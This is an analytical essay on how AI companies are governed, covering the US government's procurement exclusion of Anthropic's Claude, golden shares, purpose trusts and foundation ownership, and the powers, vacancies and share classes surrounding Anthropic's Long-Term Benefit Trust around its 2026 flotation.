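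On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on the second statute, a 2018 procurement law. It voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court had refused to suspend the exclusion in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November.

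The appeals ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The measures that Lin ruled against went much further. Anthropic gave evidence that reinstating them would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut that estimate.

A golden share would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because a veto cannot make a company agree to new terms. Procurement power at least let him punish Anthropic for refusing. Anthropic still kept both restrictions, and the dispute hurt the government too. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and by April officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its newer model, Mythos.

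The two kinds of power also differ in how far a company can contest them. A golden share covers decisions named in advance, usually on terms the company accepted, while a government with a large budget can retaliate against almost anything a company does, including its public statements. But the holder of a golden share does not normally have to give reasons, whereas the first statute required Hegseth to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. Lin could therefore check whether he had met those conditions, and she found that the record did not address which milder measures the department had considered.

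This sort of pressure made one of the board's options far more expensive without changing the voting rights, so neither Anthropic's trust nor its founders' votes could protect the company from it.

### Whether the state should have a veto

The case for a public veto starts with Sanders's argument that a handful of executives should not settle the future of AI without democratic input, and that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". Giving that power to a private trust or foundation does not fully address his concern, because voters cannot remove the trustees. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees that concentrated power is the most urgent risk from AI, but prefers a different remedy.

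Critics reply that the veto would belong to whoever runs the government. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, expects officials to use such stakes for "political agendas" and sees the U.S. Steel share as the start of the trend. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposes government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The government's treatment of Anthropic supports this concern. If Lin is right that officials set out to punish the company for its criticism, a veto over its model releases would have given them a less public way to do it.

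Sanders' commission would make abuse harder because the president would have to choose its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. A president whose party controls the Senate would still have plenty of influence, though. Another option is to have the veto cover fewer decisions. A veto over only the sale of a company to foreigners would be difficult to use against a critic, but it would let companies decide whether to release dangerous models, which is the decision that most worries people who want a public veto.

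A stake that earns money creates a separate problem, because the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. In an example from Axios, a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $150 billion, and if the government delayed a model for safety reasons and the company lost a tenth of its value, the public fund would lose $15 billion. A golden share without economic rights avoids this conflict, but its holder, like Larch's charity, loses nothing by being too cautious.

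The American Action Forum argues that government shareholders would protect established companies and deprive customers of new products. Sanders could reply that slowing AI down is part of the purpose, and the administration has shown that it can delay releases without a share. The research on privatised companies does little to settle this disagreement, because shareholders' returns do not measure what the public might gain from a slower and safer release.

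The worry that state shareholding would favour established companies is stronger for the 5% plan than for a bare veto. A government that owned part of today's leading labs and none of their challengers would have a financial reason to write rules that suited the leaders. A golden share would not give it that reason, though officials could still favour a company that had cooperated with them.

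## Purpose trusts and foundations that control companies

A founder who wants to protect a company's mission without giving the state a veto has to give that power to another holder, usually a trust or a foundation. Either can hold shares long after the founder dies, so the founder also has to decide who will enforce the holder's duties.

### Why a trust needed someone who could sue

In an ordinary trust, one person (the settlor) hands property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it for someone else (the beneficiary). A father might put shares in trust for his daughter. The trustee votes the shares and collects the dividends, and the daughter can go to court if the trustee spends the dividends on personal expenses.

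Without a beneficiary, nobody could bring that case, and the trustee could treat the property as a gift. English judges therefore refused to uphold most trusts that had only a purpose. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left money to the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of. The judge, Sir William Grant, held that a trust must have somebody for whom a court can enforce it, so her relatives got the money.

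Charitable trusts were the main exception. They have no named beneficiaries either, but the attorney general can enforce them on the public's behalf. Their purpose has to benefit the public in a way the law recognises, such as relieving poverty or advancing education. A trust to keep a profit-making company independent would have trouble meeting that requirement.

### Delaware's enforcer

Under Section 3556 of the Delaware Code, a trust for a purpose, charitable or not, is valid without a beneficiary as long as the purpose is possible to achieve. An "enforcer" takes the beneficiary's place in court. The current rules come from the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* (2025), which also applies to trusts that already existed.

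The trust document can name the enforcer. If it names nobody, or the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Anyone with a particular interest in the purpose, beyond the general public's, can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. By default, enforcers are fiduciaries who must act for the purpose rather than their own advantage.

In the trust document, the settlor can take away outsiders' right to petition and can give one person "exclusive standing", which means that nobody else can sue. The law firm Morris Nichols, in its *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update*, welcomes the clarity this gives to people who draft trusts. Exclusive standing also lets a founder make a friend the only person who can sue.

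Suppose a purpose trust holds the special share in Larch, the invented medicines company, and must keep Larch's products affordable. The trustees back a merger with a company known for raising prices. Patients could argue that they have a particular interest and ask for an enforcer who could sue the trustees, which is more than the PBC statute offers them. But if the trust document gives only Larch standing to sue, and Larch's board wants the merger, nobody will sue. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

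A purpose trust without an enforcer is easier to change, as well as harder to hold to its purpose. Delaware lets the people involved in a trust modify it by agreement, normally if the beneficiaries consent or don't object. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so every serving enforcer must consent or not object instead. If no enforcer is serving, the change can go ahead without this step unless the trust document requires otherwise.

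### Patagonia

In 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor-clothing company Patagonia, gave up its ownership of the company. All the voting stock, about 2% of the shares, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes. According to Fortune (2022), family members and their closest advisers oversee the trust, which approves appointments to the board and changes to the charter.

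The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy* cites published estimates that Patagonia is worth about $3 billion. At that valuation, the trust's stake is worth $60 million and Holdfast's $2.94 billion. If a buyer offered $4.5 billion, Holdfast's stake would gain $1.47 billion and the trust's $30 million, but only the trust could vote on the sale. Holdfast could not force the sale, even though it could do a great deal for the environment with the proceeds.

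Holdfast receives as dividends the cash that Patagonia does not reinvest, so if the board puts another $10 million into new shops, environmental causes lose nearly that much for the year. The trust can replace directors who reinvest too much or too little. Nobody with a financial interest in the company can replace the trustees, so the design depends heavily on the family and its advisers choosing good successors.

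### Steward-ownership and the veto share

Patagonia's trust has all the powers that come with shareholder votes. A more limited design, common among small European companies, gives an outsider only enough power to block a sale. Its supporters call it "steward-ownership", because the people running the company hold the votes as stewards and cannot sell them for profit.

The typical version has three kinds of share:

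- Managers or employees hold 99% of the votes, usually without a right to profits, and pass their shares on when they leave.
- A nonprofit holds a veto share with 1% of the votes.
- Founders and investors hold shares that can earn a return but carry no votes.

The owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave a share of this kind to the Purpose Foundation in 2018.

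The nonprofit can veto a sale or any change to the steward-ownership rules only because the articles require its consent. Its 1% of the votes would not be enough, because three-quarters of the votes cast can normally change a German private company's articles, and the managers have 99%.

A veto share this narrow takes little work to administer. Its holder does not need to understand the search-engine market to recognise a proposal to sell the company, and one nonprofit can hold such shares in many companies. But the holder can do little about managers who neglect the purpose without selling anything. They might stop pursuing the mission or pay themselves high salaries in place of the dividends they gave up. Patagonia's trust could dismiss a board that let this happen, if the trustees noticed.

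### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

Most of the evidence on such holders comes from northern Europe, where foundations own companies as large as Bosch and Carlsberg. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) describe these foundations as "independent self-governing entities without owners". A founder who gives shares to one cannot take them back. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) explains that a foundation can earn profits from its company but can distribute them only to charity. German family foundations are an exception because they can pay the founder's relatives. Public authorities supervise the foundations in place of owners. American tax law penalises foundations that control businesses, but Patagonia could use Holdfast because Holdfast is a different kind of nonprofit.

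Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 Danish companies owned by foundations from 2003 to 2012. They compared them with roughly 50,000 other companies a year, and then separately with large companies and with those in which a family owned at least 5%. The separate comparisons matter because the foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others 38. After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, they found these differences:

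| Foundation-owned companies | Against all others | Against large companies | Against family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Executives leaving per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Closing or merging into another company | Less likely | Less likely | No clear difference |
| Long-term investment score, from 0 to 1 | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

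The evidence on debt is the strongest. Foundation-owned companies borrow less in every comparison, which should help them through a bad year. The evidence on investment is much weaker. It rests on a score that combines growth in assets, depreciation and whether a company reported any research costs. Data on research costs were poor for unlisted companies, so even the negative result for large companies is uncertain.

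Thomsen and colleagues estimated that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others. For each age, they estimated the share of surviving companies that lasted another year, then multiplied these shares together. By this method, 30% of foundation-owned companies lasted beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the rest. This comparison is unfair to ordinary ownership because a founder typically gives a company to a foundation about 30 years after starting it. Companies that failed before then count as failures of ordinary ownership, even if their founders had planned a foundation. Starting the count at age 30 is fairer, and the gap remains wide. Of the companies that reached 30, 70% of those owned by foundations were still operating at 60, compared with 20% of the others. Unlike the estimates in the table, these do not adjust for size.

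The cause of the difference is also unclear. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that founders choose a foundation because it suits the company they already have. A cautious founder with little debt and steady profits can afford to give the company away, and it might have lasted just as long under the founder's children. This explanation fits the finding that foundation-owned companies were no less likely to close or merge than family-owned ones. A stronger test would need something unrelated to the companies, such as a sudden change in inheritance tax, that pushed some founders towards foundations. Without such a test, Thomsen and colleagues declined to recommend that governments impose foundation ownership.

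Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum*, after the study was published, that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the research. The study did not examine whether foundation ownership makes companies more profitable.

*Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Block, Jarchow and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier studies comparing foundation-owned companies with other companies. Most found no significant difference in performance, while a few found that foundation-owned companies did better or worse. Some also found that these companies employed more people than they needed and paid above-average wages. This is a cost to investors, though a founder who cared about the workforce might have wanted it.

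Block and colleagues' own study compares foundation-owned companies only with each other. They found 372 in Germany and obtained accounts for 136, covering 2006 to 2016. The 30 companies owned by family foundations, which support the founder's relatives, earned higher returns than the 106 owned by charitable ones. Companies with the founding family in management or on the supervisory board also did better. Block and colleagues had predicted this. They argued that charitable foundations often recruit from the nonprofit sector, and that these recruits may know too little about the business to supervise its managers, while relatives know the company and live off its dividends. Selection could explain part of the gap here too, since a family has more reason to stay involved in a company that is doing well.

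### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, is an example of what a foundation can do when it decides that supervision has failed. The company's A shares carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same nominal value. In November 2024, according to Novo Nordisk, the A shares made up 24.07% of the capital, so they carried 76.02% of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares and some B shares through its investment company, which gives it 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes.

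These votes let the foundation decide every shareholder election of directors. It cannot amend the company's articles alone, because an amendment needs two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting as well as two-thirds of the votes, as Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* explains. If every shareholder took part, the foundation would need support from the owners of another 38.6% of the capital. The company is still safe from a takeover, because a bidder who bought every share the foundation does not own would have 72% of the capital but less than 23% of the votes, and the foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares.

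By 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had slumped and the company had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, according to Fortune (2025). It replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar, who announced a restructuring in September. The foundation then wanted to replace much of the board too. The directors offered to add a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a bigger change, and wanted it before the annual meeting in March.

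The board gave way. On 21 October its chair, Helge Lund, said that the two sides could not agree and that the directors had called a special meeting after considering the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Seven of the eight directors whom the shareholders had elected, including Lund, did not stand again. On 14 November the meeting elected four replacements. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk who also remained chair of the foundation.

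The foundation's reasons were commercial. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) supported Doustdar and his restructuring, and said Sørensen would serve two or three years to help the company regain its growth and find a permanent chair. Such reasons were within the foundation's purpose, since the first of its four objectives is to provide a stable basis for the business. But the episode does not show whether the foundation would give up profit for medical research or any other public aim.

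Novo Nordisk's replacement of directors fits a pattern in the Danish data. Executives generally left foundation-owned companies less often, but a loss in the previous year raised departures by about 0.1 more per company than at family-owned ones. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owner-managers find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. The comparison is loose because the pattern was not clear among large companies and Novo Nordisk was replacing directors, not executives.

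Because of this speed, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent after the November meeting, although by the following spring five of eight were. Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, reports that Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, rejected Sørensen's approach and said the affair had confirmed her foundation's preference for the opposite approach. She said that if a foundation has red lines, its company needs to understand them. Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned that international investors might think worse of Danish foundations that own listed companies.

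### Control with and without a stake

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a lot to lose from a weak board because it owns about 28% of the company. A stake also gives its holder something to lose from safety measures. If a measure reduces a company's value by V, a holder that owns a fraction s of the company loses sV. If the holder cares about its own finances, it will support the measure only if it values the public benefit at more than sV. For a measure that reduces the company's value by $1 billion, that threshold is about $280 million for a foundation with Novo's stake and $20 million for a trust with Patagonia's 2%. It is zero for a trust with no stake, as it is for Larch's charity.

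But a trust with no stake also gains nothing by fixing a badly run company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation stood to recover 28% of any value a better board restored. It also had its own investment company and Sørensen, who had already run the business. A trust that owned nothing would have to find seven new directors out of a sense of duty, probably with less knowledge of the company and with money the company provided.

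A financial stake can also lead trustees to confuse a foundation's purpose with the company's profits. When the foundation's grants depend on dividends, trustees can tell themselves that whatever raises profits also serves the public. They will often be right, but are most likely to be wrong when the profitable product is itself dangerous.

The Danish and German findings on debt, survival and profits all come from foundations that own equity in the companies they control, and the founder's family is still involved in many of those companies. The findings are more relevant to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company it controls, than to Anthropic's trust, which has almost no financial interest in Anthropic.

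## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its power to choose directors

Anthropic's Series A funding documents in 2021 provided for a similar body, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to choose a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company and outside lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design. When its Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which carries the power to elect and remove some directors.

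In an announcement that year, Anthropic said that becoming a PBC had let its directors weigh the public interest, but that only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. The company thought AI might greatly harm people who never buy it or sign a contract with its makers. It wanted the power to elect and remove most directors to belong to someone who would take those people into account.

### The design of 2023

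The Trust can have up to five trustees. Anthropic said in July 2026, when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee, that trustees hold no equity in the company, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The Trust's stock originally carried a very small financial claim on the company, according to Morley and colleagues, but Anthropic's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the stock has no economic rights.

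Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. The other three, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, ran charitable organisations. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the trustees make the final choice.

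Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a way to make them reassess one another often. Short terms also make it easy for the other trustees to drop one they have fallen out with. That is useful if the trustee has been idle but harmful if no one else was asking difficult questions.

Anthropic designed the Trust's power over the board to grow in steps. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as set dates passed or the company reached fundraising targets. It would elect a majority within four years even if the company missed those targets. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and believed that a young company works better with fewer people to consult. It also created a board seat for a director elected by the Series C and later investors.

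### How the seats filled

The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about the company's charter. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joined the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson were leaving the Trust and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, was joining, and confirmed that the Trust had appointed both Kreps and Hastings.

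The Trust had shrunk by then. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the government's US AI Safety Institute, according to another LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The Trust has not had five trustees at once since Matheny left.

The board grew to seven in early 2026. Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, joined in February, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April. Anthropic then announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority of the board. The majority lasted until Kreps resigned on 22 May.

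| | Serving trustees, out of five | Directors chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 5 | None |
| Mid-2024 | 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Late 2025 | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| 14 April 2026 | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | 3 | 3 of 6 |

The count for 2026 involves some guesswork, because Anthropic did not say in April which four directors it meant. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are certain. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the fourth must be Liddell, because the charter gives the common shareholders two seats and the co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei appear to fill them. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thought the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, who is also its president. If Kingston is right, the majority in April depended on one of the managers the Trust's directors are supposed to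 oversee.

Critics have also complained that the trustees were slow to appoint directors. One of the charter's milestones was raising $6 billion in total, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, and the company had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024. The trustees therefore probably had the right to choose a majority of the board long before they used it. An Anthropic employee replied in an online discussion that the charter sets no deadline for appointments and that it is fine to take a few months to find the right person.

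The employee is right about the deadline. Anthropic promised a majority within four years, which Kingston takes to mean by September 2027, and the April announcement came 17 months before that. But a body that takes many months to fill a seat in quiet times may have trouble filling one in the week before a disputed decision.

### From a trustees' vote to a change in the company

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay releasing a model, even if they believe it is dangerous and the directors they chose see no problem with it. They would have to go through several stages instead.

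1. The trustees find out. An agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit to the Trust.
2. They vote to remove one or more of their directors and elect others. If they decide by simple majority, two people are enough when only three trustees are serving.
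3. The new directors take their seats. The trustees can choose people who take the danger seriously but cannot dictate how they vote.
4. The board votes to delay the release. If the chief executive resists, the board can replace him.
5. Managers and engineers carry out the decision, or they resign, or they drag their feet.

The fourth stage assumes that the board decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Under Delaware law, the board could still take over the decision from the managers, but the directors would first have to know about the model and want to intervene.

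Anthropic's board set up a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. The Trust had therefore appointed at least one member, and probably both, of the committee most likely to notice a dangerous model early.

The trustees also advise on safety policy. The Anthropic employee who defended the pace of appointments wrote that the company consults the trustees about changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules by which it assesses new models for catastrophic risks. The board then approves or rejects the changes. When the board had five members, the trustees also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it. These reports would give the trustees a chance to object before the release, but they would need the board to agree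 with them.

The Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. According to loops, these include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. This addresses the problem Larch's charity faced when it learned of a merger only after the board had signed it. But notice is useful only if the trustees can act before it runs out. With ten days' notice, they could put a new director on the board in time for the vote if they had a candidate ready to serve, but the notice would help little if they still had to search for one.

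The Trust's Class T share has no vote on the matters that go to stockholders generally. If the board approved a merger, the trustees would have no say in the stockholders' vote that followed, while the co-founders' Class F share would carry 50.1% of it. Accounts of the Trust sometimes make it sound stronger than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a trust that can block important decisions, which is true in the sense that the directors it chooses can vote a proposal down.

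In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it expected the trustees to concentrate on rare decisions with very large consequences. One example was making sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by foreign states, rather than put being first to market above everything else. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it saw little conflict between profit and the public good.

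That division is reasonable in principle, but ordinary strategic decisions can limit the board's later choices. If a company signs large contracts for computing power that it can pay for only by releasing new models on time, the board will find it much harder to delay a model that looks dangerous. The trustees can influence such contracts only by choosing directors who consider this risk before the company signs them.

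### One empty seat

The clearest weakness in the Trust's majority appeared after Kreps left. Under the charter that loops described in October 2026, the Trust elected four of the seven directors, the common shareholders two and the preferred shareholders one. Kreps's empty seat left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie.

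If the Trust's four directors supported a motion to postpone a release and the other three opposed it, a full board would pass the motion by four votes to three. If one of the four resigned and the seat was still empty, the vote would be three to three. In most companies a tied motion fails. That would favour managers who already had permission to proceed, but they could not get anything new approved. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei could break the tie, so his side could also pass its own motions, such as one approving the release.

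According to loops, the chief executive can use his casting vote only if he is a director without a conflict of interest in the matter. A motion to dismiss him would presumably give him a conflict. If the conflict only removed his casting vote, the motion would fail on a tie. If he also had to abstain, the Trust's directors would win by three votes to two.

A trust that elects t of n directors keeps its majority if fewer than 2t − n of its seats are empty and every other seat is filled. For four of seven, 2t − n is 1, so a single vacancy would end the Trust's majority. If it elected five of seven, the figure would be 3, and it could lose two directors and still have a majority. A director who falls ill or has to sit out a vote because of a conflict has the same effect as an empty seat.

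The trustees could have elected a replacement at any time, and nobody has reported a vote on which the two groups of directors split, so none of this means that the stockholders' directors outmanoeuvred the Trust. Still, the seat had been empty for 138 days when loops wrote about it on 7 October. In those months Anthropic had confidentially filed for its flotation and amended its charter, decisions that might have justified a full board.

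Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Trust still fills four of the seven board seats, but the founders' share now dominates the vote for the other three. The vacancy problem also remains, because the prospectus promises the Trust's directors a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which means a majority of the seats but not necessarily of the directors in office. It is unclear whether the chief executive still has the casting vote. If he does, another vacancy among the Trust's directors would again let him decide tied votes. Otherwise, a vacancy would produce deadlock, which is better for the Trust but still leaves it unable to carry a motion.

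### Who the trustees are and who chose them

The prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". That description suited the Trust of 2023 better than it suits the current one. Shah, who still chairs it, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Bernanke is an economist. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Christiano was the only trustee whose career had been in keeping AI systems under human control, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

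Before Stubbs arrived, Kingston judged that the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the loss of control over AI much less well. He made a partial exception for Bernanke, who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of human extinction from AI. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

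Anthropic has defended each appointment on its own merits. When Bernanke joined, Shah praised the independence and judgement he had shown in the 2008 financial crisis, and Daniela Amodei said that Stubbs had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". This defence has some force, because the trustees' main job is to pick directors and judge their performance, and people who have led large institutions should be good at that. The trustees can also ask the company for resources, which they might use to pay for technical advice.

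But trustees cannot easily judge a director's handling of a dangerous model unless they can judge the danger. Those who cannot must rely on experts, and most of the people who know Anthropic's unreleased models well work for Anthropic. A critic in the same online discussion as the Anthropic employee suggested that the Trust employ a member of the company's alignment team, who would report to the trustees and whom Anthropic could not dismiss. The critic also wanted some trustees to serve full-time.

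Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the founders took part. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Only Shah remains of the original five, but the earlier trustees chose the later ones, and managers have had a chance to comment on every candidate.

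Some founder involvement was unavoidable, since a new trust has no trustees to choose the first ones, but the continuing ties matter more. Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026, seven months after joining it, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The rule against holding equity removes one financial temptation for trustees, but the hope of a senior job at the company is another. There is no sign that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. A waiting period between serving on the Trust and working for the company would remove the doubt.

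The flotation also brought managers closer to the selection of directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts any "controlled company". KSL reported that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Oddly, a trust created to make the board more independent thus exempts it from a rule with the same aim. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The trustees still choose their own four directors, so this may matter mostly for the other three.

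The employee answered all these doubts by saying that critics confuse influence with control. Managers may advise the trustees, and the trustees may listen, but only the trustees can vote the Class T share. This describes their legal position fairly, but the critics were arguing that a legal power weakens if everyone expects its holders to defer. So far, nobody has reported that the trustees removed a director or elected one against the wishes of Anthropic's leaders. The public record doesn't show whether the trustees and managers have agreed about everything or the trustees have held back out of politeness.

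### The trust agreement

For more than three years, outsiders could not see the agreement that governs the Trust. The charter, available from the state of Delaware, set out the board seats and notice rights but did not explain how the trustees make decisions or what share of the stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* argued that nobody could assess this "failsafe" without knowing the size of the supermajority it required. The Trust would be hard to undo if 90% of the stockholders had to agree, but a few large investors might manage it if 60% were enough.

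In October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the agreement and a second document, the Voting Agreement. The charter implied that the Trust was a party to the Voting Agreement, which might have restricted whom the trustees could appoint. Two weeks later, the article in Bilanz complained that investors were hearing about Anthropic's soaring revenue while the company had still not disclosed the terms of the trust that controlled its board.

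Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus on 26 October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the 33 exhibits. His list also includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public, so the omission may not mean much for the future, but it leaves open whether a voting agreement influenced the Trust's earlier appointments.

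The agreement was published 24 days before the shares began trading, which gave investors time to study the terms before buying. Publication benefited the public less, because anyone can now read the agreement but only the company and long-term stockholders with large enough holdings have the right to enforce it.

Neither the company nor its stockholders are well placed to complain that the trustees have been too lenient. The company's board would normally decide whether to sue them, and the trustees choose most of the directors. Stockholders have more reason to sue over a delayed model than over a dangerous release.

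## Anthropic's founder and employee shares, and how the Trust can be overruled

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders had no special votes and had kept less of the company than the founders of large technology firms usually do. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2%. The new charter gives the seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote and other employees a vote on a few matters. According to one close reader of the prospectus, the two groups together can overrule the Trust.

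### Five classes of share

Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
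| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors, but has no general vote | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |

After the flotation, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Their Class N shares give them no say in ordinary shareholder votes. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who bought Amazon's shares could gain votes that Amazon itself could not get.

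Anthropic also gave about 5% of its stock, 846.8 million Class N shares, to its own Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class A shares would have given whoever runs the fund a large block of votes.

### Why new shares cannot dilute the founders

The charter fixes the Class F share's percentage of the vote and lets its number of votes vary. Let V be all the other votes on a general matter and F the votes of the Class F share. F must be 50.1% of the total:

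F / (F + V) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) V ≈ 1.004V

If the Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share has about 15.06 billion votes, still 50.1% of the total. Larch's charity had a fixed 101 votes against the ordinary shareholders' 100. If Larch had issued 50 more ordinary shares, the charity's share of the vote would have fallen from 50.2% to 40.2%, and it would have lost its majority.

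The fixed percentage also preserves the founders' voting power when they give away shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. With conventional ten-vote shares, they would lose votes with every gift. If they owned 14% of the voting stock and gave away four-fifths of it, and the recipients got ordinary one-vote shares, the founders' remaining 2.8% would carry about 22% of the votes, compared with 50.1% under the Class F formula.

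In practice the founders have more than 50.1% of the vote, because they can also vote their Class A shares. Lichtenberg says they have about 240 million each, or 1.68 billion in all. Judging by the size of the Public Benefit Fund, that is roughly 9% of the company after the flotation and at least about 14% of the Class A stock, so their combined vote is probably around 57%. A founder who gives shares away may still keep the votes attached to them, since Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

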